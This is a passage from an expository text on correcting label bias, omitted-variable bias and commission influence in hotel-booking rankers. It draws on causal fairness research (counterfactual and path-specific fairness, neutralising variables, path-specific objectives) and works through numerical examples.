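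The algorithm had no explicit racial input, as *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) notes, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The disparity came from the label, which was the cost of a patient's care. The algorithm used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care. According to *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), it spent an average of $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

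Even if the cost records were perfectly accurate, an accurate prediction of cost was still a biased prediction of need, and hiding race could not remove that bias.

The study describes one algorithm as it worked at the time, but researchers have continued to use the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of input features matters when the label is biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a tool that detects the distorted cost label and helps select a fairer outcome, using a sample of 1,024 patients.

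To measure the label's effect, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) compared two models that had the same features and differed only in their label. One predicted cost and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the racial gap in prediction errors by 0.47 conditions, plus or minus about 0.12. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the conditions model showed no such gap.

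Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, classify the health case as label bias, meaning that the recorded label misstates what the model should predict. They contrast it with selection bias, in which the data over- or under-represent some groups. They warn that rebalancing labels between groups is not enough to undo label bias, because the right individuals' labels have to be corrected. Similarly, giving chain and independent hotels equal average scores on a booking site would not identify which independents deserve to rank higher.

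Clicks can be the wrong label for a hotel too. If the chain's photographs make its rooms look better than they are, guests will click on it more often, and even a fully randomised log will include those extra clicks. Sales value is closer to the health case, since it measures what people spend instead of how much they benefit. A satisfaction score after the stay is a better label, but only guests who booked can give one, and the old ranking influenced who booked what. A site therefore has to check both what it records and which rankings were in use at the time.

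### Traces of past promotion in the features

Past promotion also affects the model's inputs. Under the old ranking, guests saw the chain in 780 of every 1,000 searches and the independent in 420. If the same share of views leads to a stay and a review at both hotels, the chain collects 86 percent more reviews. Its sales rank and popularity rise in the same way. The number of reviews therefore still reflects commission after commission is removed from the inputs. Amazon and Airbnb have both used features like these.

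Correcting the click labels removes part of this effect. If guests like both hotels equally, the number of reviews no longer helps to predict corrected clicks, so training gives it little weight. But guests can also see the number of reviews, and many prefer the hotel that others have chosen, which Chen and colleagues call conformity bias. Suppose the chain's longer list of reviews raises its click rate from 10 to 12 percent among guests who see the listing. Inverse propensity weighting will then correctly estimate 12 percent for the chain and 10 for the independent. No correction for position can remove this influence, because the old commission has changed how guests behave.

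These traces fade slowly if the site counts clicks over a hotel's whole lifetime. Suppose the old ranking ran for five years and the site then gives both hotels equal positions for another five. With the same number of searches in each period, the chain will still have 35 percent more total clicks. Counting only recent months shortens the delay. Dividing clicks by views works better, because 78 clicks from 780 views and 42 from 420 both give 10 percent.

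Another approach is to reduce the advantage of popular items in general. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026) changes the training objective to do this, and in its tests the most popular items consistently made up a smaller share of the recommendations. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that some products are popular because they are better or cheaper. Using a general correction against self-serving bias would push these products down along with those that are popular because they were promoted. A booking site needs its old rankings as well as its old commission rates to tell the two groups apart.

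## Training with the revenue signal and fixing it when ranking

If a site deletes commission but keeps labels that commission has influenced, training attributes part of commission's effect to the remaining features. The same weights then reflect both this bias and what guests want, and nobody can separate the two by inspecting the model. Some researchers therefore recommend including the sensitive variable during training instead, so that the model can learn that variable's effect separately, and then setting it to the same value for everyone at prediction time.

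### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose a label y depends on a legitimate feature x, such as a hotel's number of amenities, and on its commission m:

y = βx + γm + noise

An extra amenity adds β to the label, and an extra unit of commission adds γ, perhaps because hotels that paid more used to get better positions. Hotels with more amenities also tend to pay more, so m = a + δx + u. Here δ is the slope of commission on amenities, and u is the part of commission that is unrelated to them. Substituting this into the first equation gives

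y = γa + (β + γδ)x + (γu + noise)

A linear model without commission can fit only this version, so it weights amenities by β + γδ instead of β. The extra γδ is omitted-variable bias. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the weight is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4.

An error of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose location is unrelated to amenities and commission, and one hotel has five more amenities than another but a location worth 6 points less to guests. The extra amenities are worth 5 points to guests, so the hotel with the better location should rank first. The model scores those amenities at 7 points, so it ranks the other hotel first.

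Collecting more data does not remove the bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, points out that it disappears only if the omitted variable has no effect on the label or no correlation with the remaining feature. Žliobaitė gives the example of an imaginary society in which monthly salaries start at 1,000 and rise by 100 for each year of education, but immigrants get 500 less. A model fitted to ten people's salaries without their ethnicity gives a base salary of 602 and adds 128 for each year of education. The immigrants in this data have 2.6 fewer years of education on average, so the inflated weight on education widens the predicted gap between them and natives by 73 a month.

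A model that includes ethnicity recovers the true formula. Žliobaitė then replaces the ethnicity term with its average, −250, for everyone, so the recommended salary is 750 plus 100 for each year of education. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the original salaries, 333 if the model never sees ethnicity, and 260 with Žliobaitė's method, all of it due to education.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to causal effects estimated with flexible machine-learning models. It shows that analysts can put a limit on the bias if they can judge the most that the omitted variables could explain. An outside auditor without commission data might be able to use such a limit, but correcting the weights requires the data.

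### Setting commission to the same value

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this kind of correction for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. They wanted to remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than they would by banning every contentious variable. They illustrated the correction with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers.

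A booking site could use the method to neutralise commission, in a narrower sense than the SEC's. The site keeps the commission column in its training data and trains the model as usual. When a guest searches, the site replaces each hotel's actual commission with the same value, such as the average of 15, and sorts the hotels by the resulting scores.

In the two-hotel example, the training target is user value plus commission. If training has separated these two parts correctly, fixing the commission at 15 for both hotels when ranking gives the chain 50 + 15 = 65 and the independent 56 + 15 = 71, so the independent leads. Deleting the commission column but keeping the brand left the chain ahead by 70 to 66.

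The choice of 15 doesn't affect the ranking here, because any value would add the same amount to both scores. The choice can matter if commission affects some hotels' scores more than others. Suppose each unit of commission adds 1 to the chain's score but only 0.5 to the independent's. With commission set to 15, the chain leads by 65 to 63.5, but at 10, the independent leads by 61 to 60. Setting commission to zero would give the right scores of 50 and 56, but if no hotel has ever paid zero, the model has to extrapolate beyond its data.

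A deployer that added commission to the training target can simply remove it. Neutralising the revenue signal at ranking time is more useful when the deployer can't easily clean the labels, as with clicks from an old ranking that favoured high-commission hotels.

### Display position as a training feature

Many companies already treat display position this way to correct for position bias. The models that Hager and colleagues analyse use two neural networks, called towers, one for an item's relevance and one for its position. During training, the models add the two towers' outputs to predict clicks, but the live site ranks items using only the relevance tower. Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have used two-tower models.

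Other systems keep position as an input and fix its value when ranking. *COUPA* (2023), a recommender for services that people order online and use offline, sets every position to 0 on the live site. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes an e-commerce ranker that uses a default value. Its developers preferred this to inverse propensity weighting, which can be inaccurate and have high variance. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* estimates the part of an item's past position that the item's features do not explain, uses it to help predict clicks in training, and sets its effect to zero when ranking.

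*Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) reports a live test of ranking with a position feature set to a fixed value. The platform's measure of less popular items in the top six places rose by 5.7 percent, and the variety of items in the top ten rose by 3.1 percent. Engagement and financial results did not get worse. The test shows that the technique changes what customers see, but it does not show whether they found better products.

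The technique can also weaken a ranking. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports that adding position as an input and setting it to 0 for live searches lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by about 1.3 percent. The engineers suspected that the model relied on position to judge relevance, which it could not do once the value was fixed. They then randomly set position to 0 for some listings during training so that the model would depend on it less.

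This remedy can bring back some omitted-variable bias, because the model has to fit bookings without position in the records where the real position is hidden. If a booking site hid commission in some of its training records, a linear model's weight on amenities would end up between 1 and 1.4. The Airbnb engineers describe a similar trade-off, in which hiding position more often makes its effect harder to estimate accurately.

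These systems are good evidence that neutralising is practical on large sites, but they neutralise position, not commission. A site has to use a placeholder for position because no item has a position until the ranking is finished. The site already knows every hotel's commission before it ranks them, so ignoring commission would be a choice.

### A test on mortgage decisions

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, compared withholding with Pope and Sydnor's method on about two million US mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev added a known bias by randomly changing some approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials, which raised the group's denial rate from 9.5 to about 19 percent. A good correction should recover the original decisions from the altered ones.

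One model was trained on the altered decisions without ethnicity, while another included ethnicity in training. To make a prediction with the second model, Tenev drew 500 ethnicities at random from the population and averaged the applicant's scores across them. Averaging in this way, instead of using a single fixed value, suits models in which variables interact. Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity still get the same prediction.

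| | Denial rate, Hispanic or Latino | Denial rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |

The alteration widened the gap between the groups by 9.8 percentage points. Withholding ethnicity left 7.6 of those points in place, and averaging left 3.5. Tenev set both models' cut-offs to match the overall denial rate in the altered data, which was higher than in the original, so even a perfect correction would have denied too many people. The two methods predicted the original decisions almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.784 and 0.785.

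Tenev then added the bias through location instead, by denying applicants in the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic or Latino shares. One correction adjusted only for ethnicity, giving each applicant the more favourable of two predictions, one for each group. It had worked about as well as averaging in the earlier test, but now two thirds of the false denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants remained. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, although it also discarded any legitimate predictive information in the county.

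A booking site could run into the same problem. If its staff used to promote hotels by brand or partner badge instead of by commission rate, holding only the commission rate constant when ranking would leave much of the old favouritism in place. The site would have to know how staff chose which hotels to promote and hold those fields constant too.

### Fair labels and unfair predictions

A model can also create a disparity that its labels do not contain. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues measure this in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) by comparing the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels. If the gap in predictions is larger, they call the difference "introduced total variation".

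In one of their examples, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an earlier test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. The final test is fair because 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of the others pass it, regardless of sex. The earlier test is biased because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5 percent of each sex pass the earlier test.

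A model trained with squared error and without gender predicts about 0.9 for students who passed the earlier test and 0.1 for those who failed. Men and women do equally well in the final test, but the men's average prediction is 0.04 higher because 52.5 percent of men passed the earlier test, compared with 47.5 percent of women. If gender is added as an input, the disparity falls to 0. The model then raises its prediction for a woman who failed from 0.1 to 0.14, because she may still have high aptitude.

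Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works in general if the model makes the best possible predictions and its loss function rewards predicting the average label, as squared error does. Let Y be the label, X the other features and A the sensitive attribute. The average prediction for group a is then

E[ E[Y | X, A] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a]

The right-hand side is the group's average label, so the predictions have the same gap as the labels. This is desirable only if the labels are fair; otherwise the model reproduces their unfairness.

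In their example about degrees, a model learns to score job applicants from human reviewers' unfair scores. The reviewers consider degrees in mathematics and statistics equally valuable and give each 5 points, but they add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 percent of the mathematicians and 20 percent of the statisticians. When trained without gender, the model gives mathematicians 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 and statisticians 5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.4. It attributes the effect of gender to the degree, just as the effect of commission was attributed to the number of amenities.

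If 80 percent of men studied mathematics and 80 percent of women studied statistics, the model's average scores for men and women differ by 0.72, compared with 2 in the reviewers' scores. But the model penalises everyone with a statistics degree, including men, which the reviewers did not do. Someone who looked only at the overall gap would miss this and think withholding gender had worked quite well.

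The two examples need different remedies. Ashurst and colleagues report three of the gaps in the table below (0.04, 0 and 0.72), and the other three follow from their assumptions.

| How the model uses gender | Gap in music example | Gap in degree example |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Real value in training and prediction | 0 | 2 |
| Real value in training, one value for everyone in prediction | about 0.04 | 0 |

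Neutralising solves the degree problem, where the labels are biased but the feature is sound. It barely helps with the music problem, where the labels are sound but the earlier test is biased, because the model needs to know a student's real gender to interpret that test. The music example is therefore an argument against withholding, but not for neutralising.

Even the general result applies only to average predictions. In another example, applicants with a mathematics degree pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and those with a statistics degree 49 percent. A model that predicts these probabilities introduces no disparity, but one that must output "pass" or "fail" predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women from 0.012 to 0.6. Sorting hotels by score can magnify small differences in the same way.

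Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal models in which a predictor could introduce a disparity, to see how often the best predictor did. It introduced a disparity of more than 0.01 in 16 percent of them with losses like squared error, and in 20 percent with a loss that counts only whether answers are right or wrong. These percentages don't measure how common the problem is in real data, but they suggest that it can arise without a contrived example.

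### Conditions for neutralising to work

To isolate the effect of commission, the model needs training data in which commission varies among otherwise similar hotels. If every hotel in the chain pays 20 and every independent pays 10, the data don't distinguish the effect of brand from that of commission. Neutralising removes the 10-point difference if the model attributes all of it to commission, but leaves the chain 4 points ahead if the model attributes all of it to the brand. The independent is 6 points ahead on user value, so it wins only if the model attributes more than 40 percent of the difference to commission.

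Hotel identifiers cause the same difficulty, since the model cannot separate a hotel's effect from that of its rate if the hotel has always paid the same rate. In Hager and colleagues' analysis of position, not every item has to appear in every position, as long as shared items link all the positions. Similarly, if one hotel has paid both 10 and 15 and another both 15 and 20, a model in which commission has the same effect on every hotel can compare all three rates. Temporary boosts create this kind of variation. However, a hotel may buy a boost because demand is weak, and the model could then underestimate the effect of commission.

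Neutralising is least reliable where withholding fails most badly, because the R² that measures how much commission information leaks after withholding also affects how precisely a model can estimate the commission effect. In a linear model, the variance of that estimate is proportional to 1/(1 − R²), so it is 10 times as high at an R² of 0.9 as at 0, and 100 times as high at 0.99. At an R² of 1, no amount of data is enough to estimate the effect.

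User value must also not depend on commission once the other features are known. The music example violates this condition because a student's gender helps predict aptitude even when the earlier test score is known. Past promotion can cause the same problem for hotels. Suppose the label accurately measures user value, but the model's only other feature is a popularity score equal to user value plus commission. The chain's popularity is 70 and the independent's is 66. A model with commission data learns to subtract commission from popularity and gets the correct values of 50 and 56. If the site then sets commission to 15 for both, the scores become 55 and 51, and the chain ranks above the independent again.

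The condition also fails if commission is related to quality, as with the hotels that pay more because their rooms are dated. The model's commission effect then includes both past favouritism and a real difference in quality. Neutralising removes both, so the site ranks the dated hotels too high. A site can reduce this problem by adding better data on the rooms, and can reduce the popularity problem by dividing past clicks by views.

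### The signal inside the model

Neutralising leaves the deployer with a model that has learned how commission affects bookings or clicks. If the site enters the real commissions instead of 15, the same model may favour hotels that pay more. An employee could make this change with one line of code, whereas a site that had withheld commission would have to restore the data and retrain the model. This is a serious objection, especially if the deployer is under pressure to raise revenue.

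Part of the answer is that the finished model does not need a commission input. Žliobaitė makes the same distinction for ethnicity, which is needed only in training. In a neural network, the first layer multiplies commission by a set of weights. To fix commission at 15, engineers can multiply those weights by 15, add the results to the layer's constants and delete the input. The new model gives the same scores as the old one did with commission fixed at 15, but it has no input for a hotel's real commission. An auditor can then check its list of inputs as easily as if commission had been withheld from training.

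Using the revenue signal in training also gives the deployer no information it didn't already have. Tenev warns that using ethnicity data, even to remove bias, may carry legal and other risks, but commission rates are data about hotel contracts, not about people.

The deployer could still keep the original model and switch back to it, so an auditor outside the ranking team has to verify which version is live. The auditor can run the same search twice with different commission rates and confirm that the order stays the same. A model that never had commission data would also pass this check, even if its weight on amenities were 1.4, so the auditor also needs the training records to confirm that the model had the real commissions when it learned its weights.

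## Blocking causal paths from revenue to ranking

Setting commission to the same value for every hotel removes only its direct influence on the score. Commission may also have changed a hotel's price, rooms and number of reviews, and the model still receives the real values of those features. Some of these changes matter to guests, so a ranking that ignored all of them would be worse. Fairness researchers have developed methods that remove a variable's influence along some causal paths and keep it along others. They developed these methods for attributes such as race and gender, so applying them to commission extends their work.

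### Four routes from commission to the score

On a booking site, commission could reach a hotel's score by four routes:

- commission → score
- commission → past exposure → reviews → score
- commission → room price → score
- commission → the hotel's budget → condition of the rooms → score

The direct route benefits the deployer but not guests. The same is true of the exposure route, by which past promotion brings a hotel extra reviews.

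Commission can legitimately affect a hotel's ranking through price. A hotel that pays a higher commission may charge more to cover it. Guests dislike paying more, so a good ranker should move the hotel down for its price, whatever caused it. Likewise, if commission leaves a hotel with less money for repairs, guests get worse rooms and the score should reflect that. But the effect through price is legitimate only if the score counts a higher price against the hotel, which it may not do if the site targets sales value.

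Some features correlate with commission but are not on a causal path from commission to ranking. If hotels pay a higher commission for better positions because their rooms are dated, changing the commission would not change the rooms.

### The two hotels with three routes

Suppose each unit of commission has raised a hotel's price by 0.8 and brought it two extra reviews through past exposure. The trained model's score falls by 1 for each unit of price, rises by 0.25 for each review and rises by 0.5 for each unit of commission. If we leave repairs out, the effect of one unit of commission along each route is the product of the numbers on its arrows:

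direct route: 0.5

review route: 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

price route: 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8

The model scores the chain hotel at 70 and the independent at 66. The chain pays 20 and the independent pays 10. To remove a route, the site recalculates the chain's score as if the chain paid 10 along that route and 20 along the others. The independent already pays 10, so its score stays the same.

| Routes removed | Chain | Independent |
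|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 66 |
| Direct | 65 | 66 |
| Direct and reviews | 60 | 66 |
| Direct, reviews and price | 68 | 66 |

Neutralising removes only the direct route, which leaves the independent ahead by one point. Removing the review route as well restores its full lead of 6 in user value. Also removing the price route puts the chain first again, because the calculation then uses a price for the chain that is 8 units lower than guests will pay.

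### Counterfactual fairness

The last row of the table applies a definition from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that the group does not affect left as it was. If A is the sensitive attribute, X the other features and Ŷ the prediction, this means

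P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Both sides start from the same person's real data, x and a. They differ only in the value of A that goes into the causal model.

To do this calculation for the chain hotel, the site would first use the recorded data to infer the background factors that commission does not affect, such as how many reviews the hotel would have earned without promotion. It would then change the commission from 20 to 10 and recalculate the price, the reviews and the score.

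A simpler way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the attribute does not affect. On a booking site, the recommender could use location but not price or reviews.

Kusner and colleagues also describe a case in which withholding race makes predictions unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race fixes this, because the model can subtract the part of the preference that race explains, leaving a measure of aggression. A model that ranks hotels could similarly use commission data to separate reviews that a hotel earned on merit from reviews it received because it was promoted.

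Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. A model with all the data had a typical error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had an error of 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.929 and 0.918, and the second relied on stronger assumptions. The fair models' errors were 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's. This difference probably overstates the real loss of accuracy, since they believe that the grades themselves are biased by race and sex, and a fair model should not fit that bias.

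The main weakness of applying this definition to commission is that it treats all four paths alike. Kusner and colleagues accept that some problems require a version that removes only certain paths.

### Resolving variables

The standard example of a legitimate path comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied more often to competitive departments. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable, one that the sensitive attribute (here gender) affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. On a booking site, price could be a resolving variable for commission, but the number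 of reviews would not be.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" contrasts a sceptical view, which treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, with a benevolent view, which accepts every path unless it passes through a named proxy. A proxy here is an observable variable, such as a person's name, that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence the prediction. The sceptical view seems better suited to commission, because the benevolent view would accept any path that nobody thought to name, and the deployer profits from such paths.

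The benevolent view does lead to a simple correction. If a proxy P adds βP to a feature X, a linear model can use

score = λ(X − βP)

and choose λ freely. In the hotel example, β is 2 when P is commission and X is the number of reviews. A chain hotel with 140 reviews and a commission of 20 then counts as having 100, and so does an independent with 120 reviews and a commission of 10.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that withholding P is enough if no directed path runs from P to any of the model's features. For commission, this would require that past promotion had not changed reviews, sales ranks or anything else the model uses. They also show that a model without access to the sensitive attribute generally cannot remove the attribute's unresolved influence without also losing legitimate influence. In their linear example, the model would have to drop the affected feature. A site that wants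 to keep the useful part of its review counts therefore needs its commission data.

However, a model can pass this test and still have learned from biased labels. If hotels with more amenities choose to pay more commission, but paying more does not add amenities, then no causal path runs from commission to the features, and a model trained without commission passes. But if commission influenced the labels, omitted-variable bias will lead the model to give amenities too much weight. Blocking one path can shift the bias to another, as in the degree example from Ashurst and colleagues. The site therefore has to estimate the effects with commission in the training data before it blocks any path.

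### Limiting a path-specific effect during training

A path-specific effect is the part of a variable's effect that passes through chosen causal paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch delivers the nicotine without the smoke, so its effect is the effect smoking has through nicotine alone.

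For the chain hotel, the effect along the direct and review routes is

score with commission at 20 on those routes and 10 on the price route − score with commission at 10 on every route

This is 78 − 68 = 10. The 78 is the chain's current score of 70 plus the 8 points it would gain from a lower price.

Nabi and Shpitser train a model to fit the data as well as possible while keeping the unfair path-specific effect within set limits. They tried this on criminal records from Florida, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They accepted the influence of race through prior convictions but not its direct influence. Without a limit, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Requiring this multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Accuracy was 64.0 percent when they dropped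 race from the model instead.

The method did much worse at predicting which of 48,842 people in census records earned more than $50,000. Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove the effect of sex on income, both the direct effect and the effect through marital status. Together, these multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Limiting this effect to the same range as before lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Dropping sex from the inputs did not lower accuracy, but it did not remove the effect either, because marital status was still an input.

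Much of the loss comes from how the method treats new cases. A person's recorded marital status, education and job already reflect the unfair influence, so the model discards them and averages over the values such a person might have had. A hotel ranker that did this with reviews could no longer distinguish a popular chain hotel from an unpopular one that pays the same commission.

### Correcting each case at prediction time

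Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid this averaging. They keep each person's recorded data and remove only the part that the sensitive attribute added along unfair paths. In a linear model, the result is

fair prediction = ordinary prediction − path-specific effect

For the chain hotel, this gives 70 − 10 = 60. The site would get the same answer by subtracting 20 reviews from the chain's total, setting the commission input to 10 and running the model again. Reviews that commission does not explain stay in the total, so a well-liked chain hotel still ranks above a disliked one.

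The correction also fixes a case where neutralising fails. In the earlier example, where the popularity score equalled user value plus commission, setting the commission input to 15 left the chain ahead by 55 to 51. If the site also recalculates popularity with a commission of 15, the chain's popularity becomes 65 and the independent's becomes 71. The model then subtracts 15 from each and recovers the correct user values of 50 and 56.

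Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the Berkeley admissions data after adding direct discrimination against women. A model that used the discriminatory path predicted the altered decisions with 71.6 percent accuracy, while one that used only department choice reached 67.9 percent. Their corrected model reached 67.1 percent, close to the model that used only department choice. On the census data, the corrected model was about 80 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for their uncorrected model and 72 percent for Nabi and Shpitser's method.

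These results depend on a good causal model. If commission affects reviews in a way the model misses, part of that effect will stay in the score as if it were the hotel's own merit. Chiappa and Gillam reduce this error by adding a hidden variable for each affected feature and penalising any dependence between it and the sensitive attribute. With too much of this training, however, fair accuracy on the census data fell to 74 percent, no better than that of a classifier that ignores its inputs.

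Later work in Chiappa's field keeps the same correction. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) replaces the attribute with its baseline value along the unfair path only. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that correcting an individual's affected features requires an explicit model of the unobserved randomness behind them. For a hotel, that randomness is everything apart from commission that explains why it has 140 reviews rather than 100.

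### A path-specific recommender

This is harder in recommenders because most causes of a user's behaviour are unmeasured. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the example of race, which can influence recommendations through stereotypes but also through culture. Few people would object if a shop recommended chopsticks to East Asian customers. Their system summarises each user in two lists of numbers, one for legitimate interests and one for unfair influences, and uses only the first to make recommendations.

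They treat past overexposure as an unfair influence, because an earlier recommender may have shown some groups too many items of a certain kind. They also prove that an ordinary recommender that accurately predicts past behaviour will reproduce such influences even if it never receives the sensitive features.

The system needs some examples of unfair recommendations to separate the two lists. In a test on LinkedIn job advertisements, Zhu and colleagues used the ones people had dismissed. The data covered 8,896 users and about a million interactions, and the sensitive features were age, gender and education. The table shows how well each model recovered the jobs people had interacted with, and how often its top ten included dismissed jobs.

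| Treatment of the sensitive features | Recall in top 20 | Hit rate on dismissed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Used as inputs | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Withheld | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| All influence removed | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Unfair influence removed | 0.202 | 0.065 |

Withholding the features lowered recall by 19 percent and barely changed the hit rate on dismissed jobs. The path-specific model lowered that hit rate by 10 percent and recall by less than 2 percent. Removing all influence of the features lowered the hit rate the most, by 18 percent, but lowered recall by 23 percent.

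To check whether the path-specific model was simply weaker, Zhu and colleagues stopped training the ordinary model early, so that the two recommended about equally well. The ordinary model's hit rate on dismissed jobs was 0.071, still well above the path-specific model's 0.065. But dismissed advertisements are a poor measure of unfairness, because people also dismiss jobs that are too far away or badly paid. Better evidence comes from simulated versions of film and video-game data, in which Zhu and colleagues set the unfair influences themselves and found the same pattern.

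A booking site would have to adapt this method to describe hotels instead of users, with one list for a hotel's appeal and another for the effects of promotion. It could use hotels it knows it boosted as examples. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a system, so we don't know whether the two lists would separate as well as they do for users.

### Path-specific objectives

All these methods correct predictions. If a ranker also learns by trial and error which lists raise its target, the site has to remove the ranker's incentive to steer guests towards high commissions. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives do this by scoring each action as if a protected variable had followed a default course.

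They call a variable delicate if people cannot easily specify what it should be and a system could do harm by deliberately changing it. Users' political beliefs are one example. If Z is the delicate variable, a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action, the objective is

value of a = expected target if the system takes action a, but Z develops as it would have under ā

The action can no longer gain anything by changing Z, so the control incentive over Z disappears.

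In their simplest example, an agent fetches an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The objective removes the incentive to cause a change but still lets the agent benefit from one that has already happened.

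The default course can come from a trusted policy, from a rule for how the variable normally develops, or from the variable's current value. The default must not depend on the action under consideration, because the incentive would return.

### A simulation of changing preferences

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender earned a reward of 1 whenever a user clicked. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The recommenders learned from clicks, and every 10 steps the most successful ones replaced the least successful. An ordinary recommender could therefore do well by making its users' tastes more predictable.

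The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They then changed the score that decided which recommenders survived, so that it measured how well each one would have done if preferences had followed the default course.

Over 100 random seeds, preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, while accuracy stayed similar and loyalty changed at about the same rate. All three kinds of default worked, and a random policy did slightly better than the other two. None added more than 15 percent to training time.

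Some drift remained even when a policy recommended articles at random, because simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed the same user the same topic more often. Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

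The simulation protected preferences rather than revenue, so it is not direct evidence about commission. It is still relevant to a deployer that launches whichever model earns the most, because the researchers changed only the rule for selecting recommenders.

### Applying the method to revenue

Suppose a ranker's target is user value plus λ times commission income, and each ranking affects only one booking. Let v(a) and m(a) be the user value and income that result from ranking a. If the site treats income as the protected variable, the path-specific objective is

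v(a) + λm(ā)

The second term depends on the default ranking ā but not on a, so it is the same for every ranking the site can choose. The best ranking is therefore the one with the highest v(a), as if the site had dropped revenue from the target. When λ = 1 and the default ranking puts the independent first, the chain scores 50 + 10 = 60 and the independent scores 56 + 10 = 66. If the default puts the chain first instead, both scores rise by 10 and the order stays the same.

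In this simple case, the method only adds complexity. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for variables that are hard to put a value on, but a deployer can read its income from its accounts and delete the term. A team that selects models by user value plus profit could likewise drop profit from the total.

The two approaches differ when income affects another part of the target. Suppose the site spends 70 percent of each commission on a discount for the same guest's next stay, and its target counts only the guest's total benefit, including the discount. The target has no revenue term, but the chain still scores higher, with 50 + 14 = 64 against 56 + 7 = 63 for the independent. The ranker therefore has an incentive to raise commission income, because income pays for discounts. A path-specific objective that holds income at 10 sets both discounts to 7, so the independent scores higher, with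 63 against 57.

It isn't clear that the site should want this correction. The guest is one point better off with the chain and its larger discount. But the site also keeps 6 from a booking at the chain and only 3 at the independent, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much guests value the discounts. Holding income at its default protects guests against this, but they lose the one point if the site estimated that value honestly.

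### Drawing the wrong graph

Every method here starts from a causal graph, and observational data may not be enough to identify the right one. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that generate identical data and have the same best predictor. That predictor shows unresolved discrimination in one graph but not in the other, so no statistical test on the data can determine whether unresolved discrimination is present. Kusner and colleagues point out that even with experiments, infinitely many sets of equations can fit the results but imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

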